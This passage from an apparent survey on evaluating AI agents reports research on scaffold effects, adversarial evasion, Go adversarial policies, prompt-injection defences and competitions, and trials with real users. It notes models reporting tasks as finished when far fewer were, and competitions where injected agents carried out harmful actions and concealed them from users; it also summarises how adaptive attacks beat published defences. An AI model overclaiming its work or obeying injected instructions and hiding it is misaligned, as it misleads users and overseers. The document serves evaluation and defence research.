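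| Model | Scaffold | Reported as finished | Confirmed by the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenManus | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Browser Use | 99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenHands | 46% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Browser Use | 99% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenHands | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenManus | 100% | 59% |

Changing the scaffold changed Gemini's success rate by 25 points. In OpenManus, GPT-5.6 Luna reported that it had finished every task, but it had finished only 59%. In OpenHands, its reports were close to the truth. Overconfidence therefore depends partly on the scaffold, and a developer may be able to reduce it without changing the model. Each pair had only one run, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

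The table also shows a weakness of changing one condition at a time. OpenManus was the best of these scaffolds for Gemini and the worst for GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer who tested scaffolds only with Gemini would pick OpenManus, and after switching to GPT-5.6 Luna would score about 11 points lower than with Browser Use. The effect of one change can depend on the other conditions, and detecting this requires varying two conditions together, which takes many more runs. Bai and colleagues also mostly applied their changes one at a time, though they note that several can occur at once on a real website.

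### Why one study found sturdy agents and others found fragile ones

Rabanser and colleagues found that changing tool formats had almost no negative effect on agents' performance, while Ishmam and Marino found that some agents' success rates fell by more than half on a different version of a site. Four explanations for this difference are plausible, and the results above help to choose between them.

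*Stronger models* may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. The agents on the redesigned websites used small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), whereas the reliability study included some of the best models of its time. But GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all in the reliability study, and each lost about half of its score in the experiment with click rules. GPT-5.2 fell from 55.5% to 23.4%.

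Visual input clearly matters for some models. The same Qwen model was much more sensitive to redesign when it worked from labelled screenshots than when it read the page's code. The agents in the reliability study received their tool results mostly as text. A result from Emelyanov and colleagues is also consistent with an effect of visual input. One newer model succeeded on 74% to 76% of tasks in scaffolds that gave it the page's structure, but on 48% in one that gave it only screenshots. The scaffolds differed in other ways too, so visual input may not explain the whole gap.

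Fine-tuning on a single version made a text-reading agent fragile, which it had not been before. A company that fine-tunes an agent on its own systems may therefore get a higher score today but a larger drop when those systems change. The reliability study used models as their developers supplied them, so it did not test this effect.

*Depth of change.* The altered tool formats changed names and layouts but not how the tools worked. The redesigned websites also changed some of the steps needed to complete a task, yet text-reading agents without fine-tuning lost little performance. The new click rule changed what an action does, and every model performed worse under it. This evidence suggests that how different a page looks is a poor guide to the risk, and that it is more useful to check whether the agent's usual action still has its usual effect.

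The strength of the perturbation also matters when comparing studies. In the reliability study, about 2% of tool calls ended in a lasting error. Bai and colleagues made 35% of actions fail, and the average score dropped by 8 points. Both groups say they tested robustness to faults, but the difference in strength alone could explain why the reliability study found almost no effect.

### Novelty that the agent's developers did not choose

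All these experiments test changes that are common enough for a researcher to think of. Edge cases are harder to test, because a test can't easily include a situation nobody has anticipated. The main experimental attempt to include such situations is SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2019.

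The programme's main idea was to have some teams invent novelties and others build agents without knowing which novelties those agents would face. Many of the tests used games, including Monopoly and a copy of Angry Birds. An agent played a number of ordinary games, and then the testers permanently changed something about the game without announcing when. In Monopoly, for example, they might bias the dice. They then measured whether the agent detected the change, how often it raised a false alarm, and how well it played afterwards.

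This design removes one source of inflated scores, because developers can't prepare an agent for a particular change they don't know about. It also separates noticing a change from adapting to it, which the other experiments mix together. An agent may notice that something is wrong but not know what to do, or it may adjust its play without reporting a change. The refund agent needs to notice changes more than it needs to adapt to them, since it can pass a strange case to staff.

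The results do not transfer easily to a refund agent. Games have clear rules and scores, and most of the agents tested were not language models with tools. The novelty also persisted from one game to the next, so an agent could learn to handle it. The customer with a ticket for three airlines appears only once, so the refund agent has to get that case right, or hand it over, on its first attempt.

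### The limits of any list of changes

Even in SAIL-ON, a person had to think of each novelty. Giving that job to a separate team makes the test fairer, but the test still includes only novelties that the team could imagine and program.

A list of changes to test can omit ordinary conditions, as the paraphrases in the reliability study show. Each paraphrase had to contain all the information in the original, but real customers often leave information out. The test doesn't cover a customer who writes only that his wife's ticket is on the other email. A refund agent could score 100% on the paraphrases and still mishandle his request. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only part of what deployed agents face, and they recommend benchmarks that can generate new variations automatically. Such a benchmark can produce combinations that nobody wrote down, but only from the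 kinds of change that its author built in.

Historical records are another source of changes to test. Ishmam and Marino used old web designs stored by the Internet Archive, which makes their test more realistic but limits it to changes that have already happened. Deliberate attackers are a separate problem because they look for inputs that the list of tested changes left out.

A list of changes also doesn't show how often each will occur. An average over six perturbations weights them equally, but the airline will not encounter them equally often. Suppose an agent succeeds on 54% of tasks normally and on 26% where a click rule has changed. If 2% of the websites it visits have the changed rule, its overall success rate falls by about half a point. If the airline's own booking system adopts the rule, every task is affected and the rate falls by 28 points. The experiment measures the same effect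 in both cases, so evaluators need information about the deployment to tell which case applies.

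## Tests against an opponent who adapts

A fraudster repeats whichever story works on the refund agent, so the frequency of fraud depends on how the agent responds. A booking system, by contrast, changes just as often however well the agent copes. Tests of evasion therefore don't measure the average error over a fixed mix of cases.

### Average error and worst-case error

Let f be the agent, x a case and y the correct response. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 1 if the agent's response is wrong and 0 if it is right. Writing E for the average over cases as they occur in deployment,

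average error = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

An attacker can replace x with another version, x′, from a set Δ(x) that contains every version within the attacker's budget, including x itself. For malware, Δ(x) contains the modified programs that still do the same harm. The worst-case error is

worst-case error = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ in Δ(x)

A case now counts as an error if any version of it gets past the agent. The correct response y stays the same, because disguising a fraud doesn't make it legitimate. With concept drift, y changes even if nobody disguises the case.

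In the refund example, the agent accepted one of the fraudster's 30 stories. If all 30 arrive equally often, the agent's average error on fraud is 3.3%. A fraudster who tries three different stories at random has a 10% chance of finding the one that works, and one who tries 15 has a 50% chance. If the fraudster can try every story, the worst-case error is 100%.

The airline can then correct the agent's handling of that story. The agent's error on the old 30 falls to zero, and the fraudster writes new ones. In the formula, the attacker picks x′ after the developer has settled on f, so the attacker searches again after every repair. A test that replays old attacks reverses this order, because the developer settles on f after the attacks have been written.

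Even a skilled attacker searches only part of Δ(x), so the attack success measured in a test is a lower bound on the worst-case error. The test can therefore prove that an agent is vulnerable but not that it is safe.

None of this means much until the tester says what the attacker can do. That description is called a threat model. Besides the attacker's goal and the changes that count as allowed, it has to specify:

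- *Knowledge.* The fraudster may know only the published fare rules, or also the agent's instructions and how its fraud filter works.
- *Access.* A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internal numbers. A black-box attacker sees only what comes out, which may or may not include confidence scores.
- *Number of attempts.* An airline that closes an account after three rejected claims allows far fewer than a website that anyone can query all night.
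- *Cost.* Attacks take computing power, money and time, and some carry a risk of arrest.

### Repairing drift without repairing evasion

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a repair for drift also helps against evasion, and vice versa, as it should if the two were the same problem. They trained seven Android malware detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested them in time order on later apps, about 10% of which were malicious. They also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that disguises malware without changing what it does.

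The score over time in the table is the Area Under Time of the monthly F1 scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the detectors and both training years. Attack success is the share of disguised malware that got past a detector, also averaged over time. It covers only malware that every detector caught before it was disguised, so malware missed because of drift doesn't count as a successful attack.

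| Repair | Score over time | Attack success, white-box | Attack success, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning (400 labelled apps a month) | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning with new disguised malware at each update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

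Active learning nearly doubled the score over time but barely slowed the attackers. Adversarial training, which adds successfully disguised malware to the training data, did the reverse. Doing one after the other worked fairly well, but the monthly updates removed some of the protection. Only the method in the last row, which repeats both repairs every month, did relatively well on both measures. For comparison, the unrepaired detectors averaged an F1 of about 80 in their first month.

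The near-zero attack rates in this table apply only to attackers that learned their tactics at the start and never practised against the repaired detectors. In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues gave attackers full (white-box) access to detectors that had been through adversarial training. The new attacker succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and an older type 16.3%. Against one of the seven detectors, the older type succeeded 51% of the time.

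The protection also depended on the attacker using only disguises the detectors had been trained against. When the researchers trained detectors against half of the available disguises, attackers limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time. Attackers with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time, which corresponds to a larger Δ(x) in the formula.

Active learning failed to stop even attackers who did not adapt, which is good evidence that repairing drift does not stop evasion. The evidence that adversarial training stops evasion is weaker, because it holds only for the disguises the training covered. Drift and evasion are also harder to separate outside the laboratory, because malware authors change their programs partly to avoid detection, and those changes then show up in the archives as drift.

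*REPLICANT* also measured how much attackers gain by reacting to a detector's verdicts. Black-box attackers who prepared their disguises on a practice detector and then submitted the finished apps to the real one got 43.3% of them through. When the same attackers could revise an app after each verdict, up to 20 submissions in all, their success rate rose to 78.8%.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

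Strong performance on ordinary cases does not protect an agent from an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. The programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by steering it into positions where it made terrible mistakes, typically involving a ring-shaped group of stones, rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned the method and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

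Go ought to be an easy place to fix such a problem. The rules never change, an opponent can make only a limited number of moves, and people can explain to a beginner how to defend against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- *Training on the known attack.* KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker. After further training against this version, the attacker's win rate went from 0% back up to 92%, for 8% of the computing power that the defence had used.
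- *Nine rounds of attack and repair.* The final version beat almost every earlier attacker almost every time. A newly trained one won 81% of its games, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into training the defender.
- *A different type of neural network.* The researchers suspected that KataGo's design caused the blind spot, so they trained a professional-level program with another design. The same kind of attack beat it.

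The defences helped somewhat. The attackers generally won less often when KataGo examined more positions before each move. But the best attacker still won 56% of games against a May 2024 version set to examine a very large number of positions, even though that version had more than a year of training against the known weakness.

These attackers could practise against a frozen copy of the program as often as they liked, which few companies would allow. But the human experts didn't need that access to use the weakness once it had been found. Finding a weakness can take much more work than using it, so a threat model that covers only what one attacker can discover alone may be too optimistic. In refund fraud, for example, attackers would learn methods from travel forums.

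### Twelve defences for language models

Unlike Go programs, language-model agents receive the developer's instructions and the material they read as one stream of text, and they cannot reliably distinguish the two. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by hiding hostile instructions in content such as an email or a web page. For the refund agent, a scanned letter might contain instructions to the agent as well as the customer's story.

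Developers have proposed many defences and often reported that almost no attacks got through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 of them, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to bypass the model's safety training. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. The new attackers could observe how the defended system responded and try again. One automated method had 32 sessions of five attempts each for every target.

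Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences that add clarifying instructions to the prompt had let through as little as 1% of the attacks in a standard set. They let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones.
- A model that its developers had trained to resist injections went from 2% to 96%.
- Of four filters that scan text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.

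Attackers who didn't know about the hidden check used by a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time, while those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the check secret reduced the success rate, but not enough to make the agent safe.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and people beat every challenge in it. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants' result reflects the best of several hundred people, so it is the right measure of worst-case error but a poor guide to what a typical fraudster could do.

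Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the failure rates can't be used to rank them. They gave attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a larger competition that tested the agents themselves. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and succeeded over 62,000 times. The published success rates are 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside content and 5.7% for direct requests. The organisers then reran a selected set of strong attacks, which succeeded nearly 100% of the time against most models with ten attempts per target.

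A newer competition dealt only with prompt injection and had a stricter condition for success. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and conceal it in its final reply to the user. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

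The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The share of scenarios is closer to a worst-case error than the rate per attempt, which is an average over everyone who tried.

Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 324 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. If each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, only about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. So the weakness seems to be concentrated in certain tasks, which a company could find and give to staff.

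Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the competition, 44% to 81% of the time. But none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who tested Claude Opus 4.5 only with those attacks would have measured an attack success rate of zero.

More capable models were not clearly safer. The correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success was weak (−0.31), and with 13 models it could easily be chance. Models from the same developer tended to have similar attack success rates, so training methods probably matter more than general ability. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may have changed a lot since. When the researchers re-ran a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

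Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. That is reasonable given how much participants knew, but skilled attackers could do better than the average, which includes many beginners. A few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes.

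### Are laboratory attackers unrealistically strong?

A company might reasonably object that real fraudsters don't get 160 automated attempts per target, see the agent's conversation or compete for prize money. If real attacks are rare and crude, a 95% failure rate against experts is a poor reason not to deploy an agent.

The best evidence for this objection comes from scans of the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a large public archive for known injection phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Including two further sources, they found 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Many were not attacks in the usual sense. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to identify bots,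 while about 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation.

Few of the injected instructions worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models processed pages that contained them. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. An agent that read 10,000 random pages a month would encounter an injection about once a year. At the highest compliance rate, 8%, it would obey one about every 13 years.

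Google scanned the same archive and also found little sophistication. Most of the injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away, and only a few aimed to steal data. However, malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts with that percentage, so the growth could be from a small base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published further evidence of real attacks in the same week.

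Both scans probably undercount the attacks that matter most. They began by searching for known phrases, which a careful attacker avoids. Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful injections looked like ordinary text. Google's scan also left out most social media, and neither scan could cover private email, where an attacker can choose the victim.

Weaker attackers also often succeed in laboratory tests. The black-box attackers in *REPLICANT* saw only the detector's verdicts and had 20 submissions per app, but they succeeded 78.8% of the time. Attackers who chose their disguises at random under the same limits succeeded 59.4% of the time. These attacks targeted malware detectors, and the rates for agents will differ, but a more realistic threat model does not guarantee a low success rate.

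The objection is therefore right about the frequency of attacks but weaker on vulnerability to them. The expected loss depends on both, and frequency can change quickly because attackers respond to what they can gain. Google expects more attacks as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that prompt injection requires continuing work rather than a single fix. An agent that summarises random web pages may face few serious attacks today, but the refund agent pays money to people who send it text, so the airline's fraud records are a better guide to how many attempts to expect.

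## Trials with real users and real work

Most people who write to the refund agent are honest customers, but they can still make it fail by misreading its question, or by giving up after its second reply and phoning instead. A trial with real people includes such behaviour without anyone having to anticipate it.

A randomised trial assigns the system to users at random. For a month, say, the airline randomly sends each new request to either the agent or a member of staff. On average, both groups contain the same mix of altered itineraries and muddled emails. If clearly fewer of the agent's customers get the right refund, the agent is the cause. Comparing the months before and after launch would not establish this, because the requests may have changed too.

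A trial of this kind compares the agent with an alternative. An agent that gets 75% of requests right is an improvement if staff get 70% right, but a bad idea if they get 95% right. The airline also needs the laboratory score for the same version of the agent to measure how far the trial result falls short of it.

Most published trials test people who use a model as an assistant, not agents that act alone. Their results describe the person and model together, because a programmer may catch the model's mistakes and a patient may ignore its good advice. These trials are good evidence of how people lose or add information, but they don't measure how often an agent succeeds when working alone.

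### Medical advice

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether language models help the public decide what to do about symptoms. Their paper, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The trial used ten written medical scenarios and asked 1,298 participants to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

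When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A developer who had relied on them would have noticed some decline in performance, but would have overestimated real users' success rate by at least 26 percentage points.

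Information was lost in both directions. Participants often described their symptoms incompletely, for example by mentioning stomach pain but not where it was. GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition in only 65.7% of its conversations. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Very roughly, half of the drop from 95% to 34% happened before the model made its suggestions and half afterwards. A medical exam can't detect either loss, because the model receives a complete description and is graded on its own answer.

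The participants were acting out scenarios, and people in real pain might describe it either more or less carefully than they did. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might prompt the user to say where the pain is.

### Experienced programmers

For METR's best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

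| Source of estimate | Effect of allowing AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured over 246 tasks | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the increase in working time is 2% to 39%, so the trial is decent evidence of a slowdown but leaves its size very uncertain. The developers reported their own working times, and the estimate adjusts for task difficulty. Without that adjustment, the slowdown would be 34%, because the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder.

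Setting the tasks in advance also affected the result. Some earlier studies measured productivity by lines of code or completed changes. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

The developers were free to ignore the AI tools, so a slowdown means they misjudged when the tools would help or cared about something other than speed. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation in the developers' forecasts, but the evidence for the second was unclear. They also found that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and lost more time on tasks they knew well. Those comparisons involve few tasks and are only suggestive. The researchers warn against applying the result to smaller projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time.

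### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that allowing AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

The estimate for the original group of developers went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes it as essentially unchanged. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but only ten of the 16 developers returned, and the tools, tasks and pay had all changed.

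METR considers the new figures very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer holds back two of the four that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of 12.5%, and if the developer holds back all four, it will measure no saving.

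METR therefore thinks the estimates are likely to be a lower bound on the real speedup. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how large a speedup could be hidden by selection. It found a 20% speedup under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. Developers who refused to take part could have gained more than that, and no reanalysis can recover tasks they never submitted.

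Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, including one who completed none of these tasks. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. Such trials would prevent developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but would no longer test them on their own work.

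### A trial with nine successes

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners with laboratory work, out of concern that people could misuse such skills. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The researchers registered the main outcome, completion of a core sequence of tasks, before the trial began.

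Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's 6.6% is accurate, that interval corresponds to a completion rate with models of 1.6% to 17%.

The trial therefore doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success almost two-thirds of the time.

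Other results point to a modest benefit. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, although the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a later step in a task has also passed the earlier ones. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated 1.42-fold improvement in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

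The models had scored well on benchmarks in the subject. But experts write benchmark questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Over the weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

### Simulated and real customers

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so τ-bench simulates its customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people on 165 τ-bench tasks and kept the same agent, GPT-5.2.

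The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8%. Several differences in behaviour could explain this. People sent short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give names and order numbers at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly, whereas people complained.

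Making a simulator more realistic is not easy. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers. Some of its behavior became more human, but on a small set of tasks its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it became worse at predicting the agent's success.

They also asked participants whether the agent had done what they wanted. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. These figures imply that participants and the check disagreed on nearly half of all conversations. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in τ-bench, but customers aren't a perfect standard either, because a customer who gets a refund that the fare rules forbid will probably be happy with the result.

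A second study found that tests with simulated customers underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They measured difficulty by how often the agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. Its success rate with people was 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

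Chance probably explains part of the first difference. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks would have had higher success rates if repeated with the same simulator. Chance doesn't readily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but neither figure is precise because there were only three tasks at each level.

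Success rates also varied between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 or over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though one of those groups had only 22 participants. Differences between the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and could be due to chance. An airline that tests its agent with one simulated customer would miss this variation.

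In both studies, people acted out someone else's request. They had no money at stake, and they had the details in front of them, which real customers often don't. The gap between simulated and real customers could therefore be larger than these studies found. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then testing a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking of agents holds.

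### Agents that act alone

Randomised field trials of agents working without human help are rare. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised field trial with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Workers in the treatment group supervised the agent's chats, so the trial can't show how the agent would perform unsupervised.

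In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. The agent conducted its interviews alone, but recruiters evaluated them and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the agent were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a recruiter. An earlier abstract of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports that 18% more started work and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results.

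Retention rose almost as much as job starts, so the extra recruits seem to have stayed about as often as the others. This is some evidence that the agent's interviews didn't increase offers only by making weak candidates look stronger. However, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical faults disrupted about 7% of the agent's interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its notes.

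This result shows that agents don't always disappoint outside the laboratory. But an interview agent only collects information, and a recruiter may notice a misunderstood answer before anyone acts on it, a check that the refund agent lacks.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold goods on behalf of the company's employees without consulting anyone until the deals were done. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and in two of them each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger model negotiated better deals and that people with the weaker one didn't notice. If that holds elsewhere, customer satisfaction is a poor way to detect an agent's decline. The experiment didn't compare agents with people trading for themselves, though, and employees exchanged real goods in only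 one of the four markets.

### Models change faster than trials

By the time a trial appears, its models are often out of date. Alibaba also ran a trial of an AI assistant for 5,940 customer-service staff, which *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes. The delays between the end of a trial and its paper vary widely:

| Trial | Ended | Paper | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's assistant for staff | February 2024 | March 2026 | 2 years |
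| Alibaba's supervised agent | August 2024 | May 2026 | 20 months |
| Hong and colleagues | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Becker and colleagues | June 2025 | July 2025 | 1 month |

Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for policymakers, who must decide whether to act while AI systems improve quickly and evidence of their risks arrives slowly.

Models can change during a trial. Participants in the biology trial got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Adding these models kept the trial realistic, because the novices would otherwise have been using older models than the public. As a result, the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models rather than to particular versions.

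METR's second trial gives some support to the objection that disappointing results are out of date because models have since improved. The objection is weaker for the Oxford trial, where much of the loss came from what people left out and what they did with the answers. Newer models might ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, but only another trial with people would show whether this would eliminate the loss.

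An airline could shorten the delay by continuing to send a random 5% of requests to staff after launch. Each time it changed the agent's model, it would already have a comparison group for the same weeks. The airline's staff may object to handling requests that the agent could take, just as METR's developers resisted working without AI. But the airline assigns the requests itself, so staff can't withhold any from the random assignment.

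## Case studies of agents on long real-world tasks

The airline can run a trial because it has thousands of short requests to assign at random. When a single task takes an agent a week and costs thousands of dollars, researchers can usually afford only a few runs. They learn little from these about how often the agent succeeds, but they can follow each run closely enough to find out why it went wrong.

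### Why benchmarks can mislead in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues argue for case studies because benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do.

Benchmarks overstate how well agents do real work because any definition of success precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Some software for running benchmarks, such as the Harbor platform, also trains models. Keeping the test tasks secret only partly solves this, because the training tasks may closely resemble them. Unlike contamination, this problem can arise even if the model has never seen the answers. The model may have had a lot of practice at tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check, which many real jobs lack.

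Benchmarks understate an agent's ability when it could do the task but fails for an incidental reason, such as a website that limits requests or requires a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out). With several hundred tasks, there are too many for a person to step in and help on each one. Cost also keeps benchmark tasks small. Anthropic's C compiler experiment cost about $20,000, so a benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost about $2 million per model.

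Whether failing a CAPTCHA should count against the agent depends on how the result will be used, as it does with connection errors. Kapoor and colleagues would let a person solve the CAPTCHA, because they mainly want early warning of abilities that agents now have only under favourable conditions but that may soon be widespread.

### Getting an app into the App Store

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is the group's project for running case studies regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was deliberately easy, but the agent also had to obtain signing certificates, write a privacy policy and put it online, prepare screenshots, complete Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers. The study fits all five of the group's dimensions for an open-world case study.

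The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had full control of a virtual Mac, along with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The researchers first did two dry runs, which stopped before submitting anything to Apple, and fixed the faults they found in the scaffold. Preparation took about eight hours of their time and cost $50.

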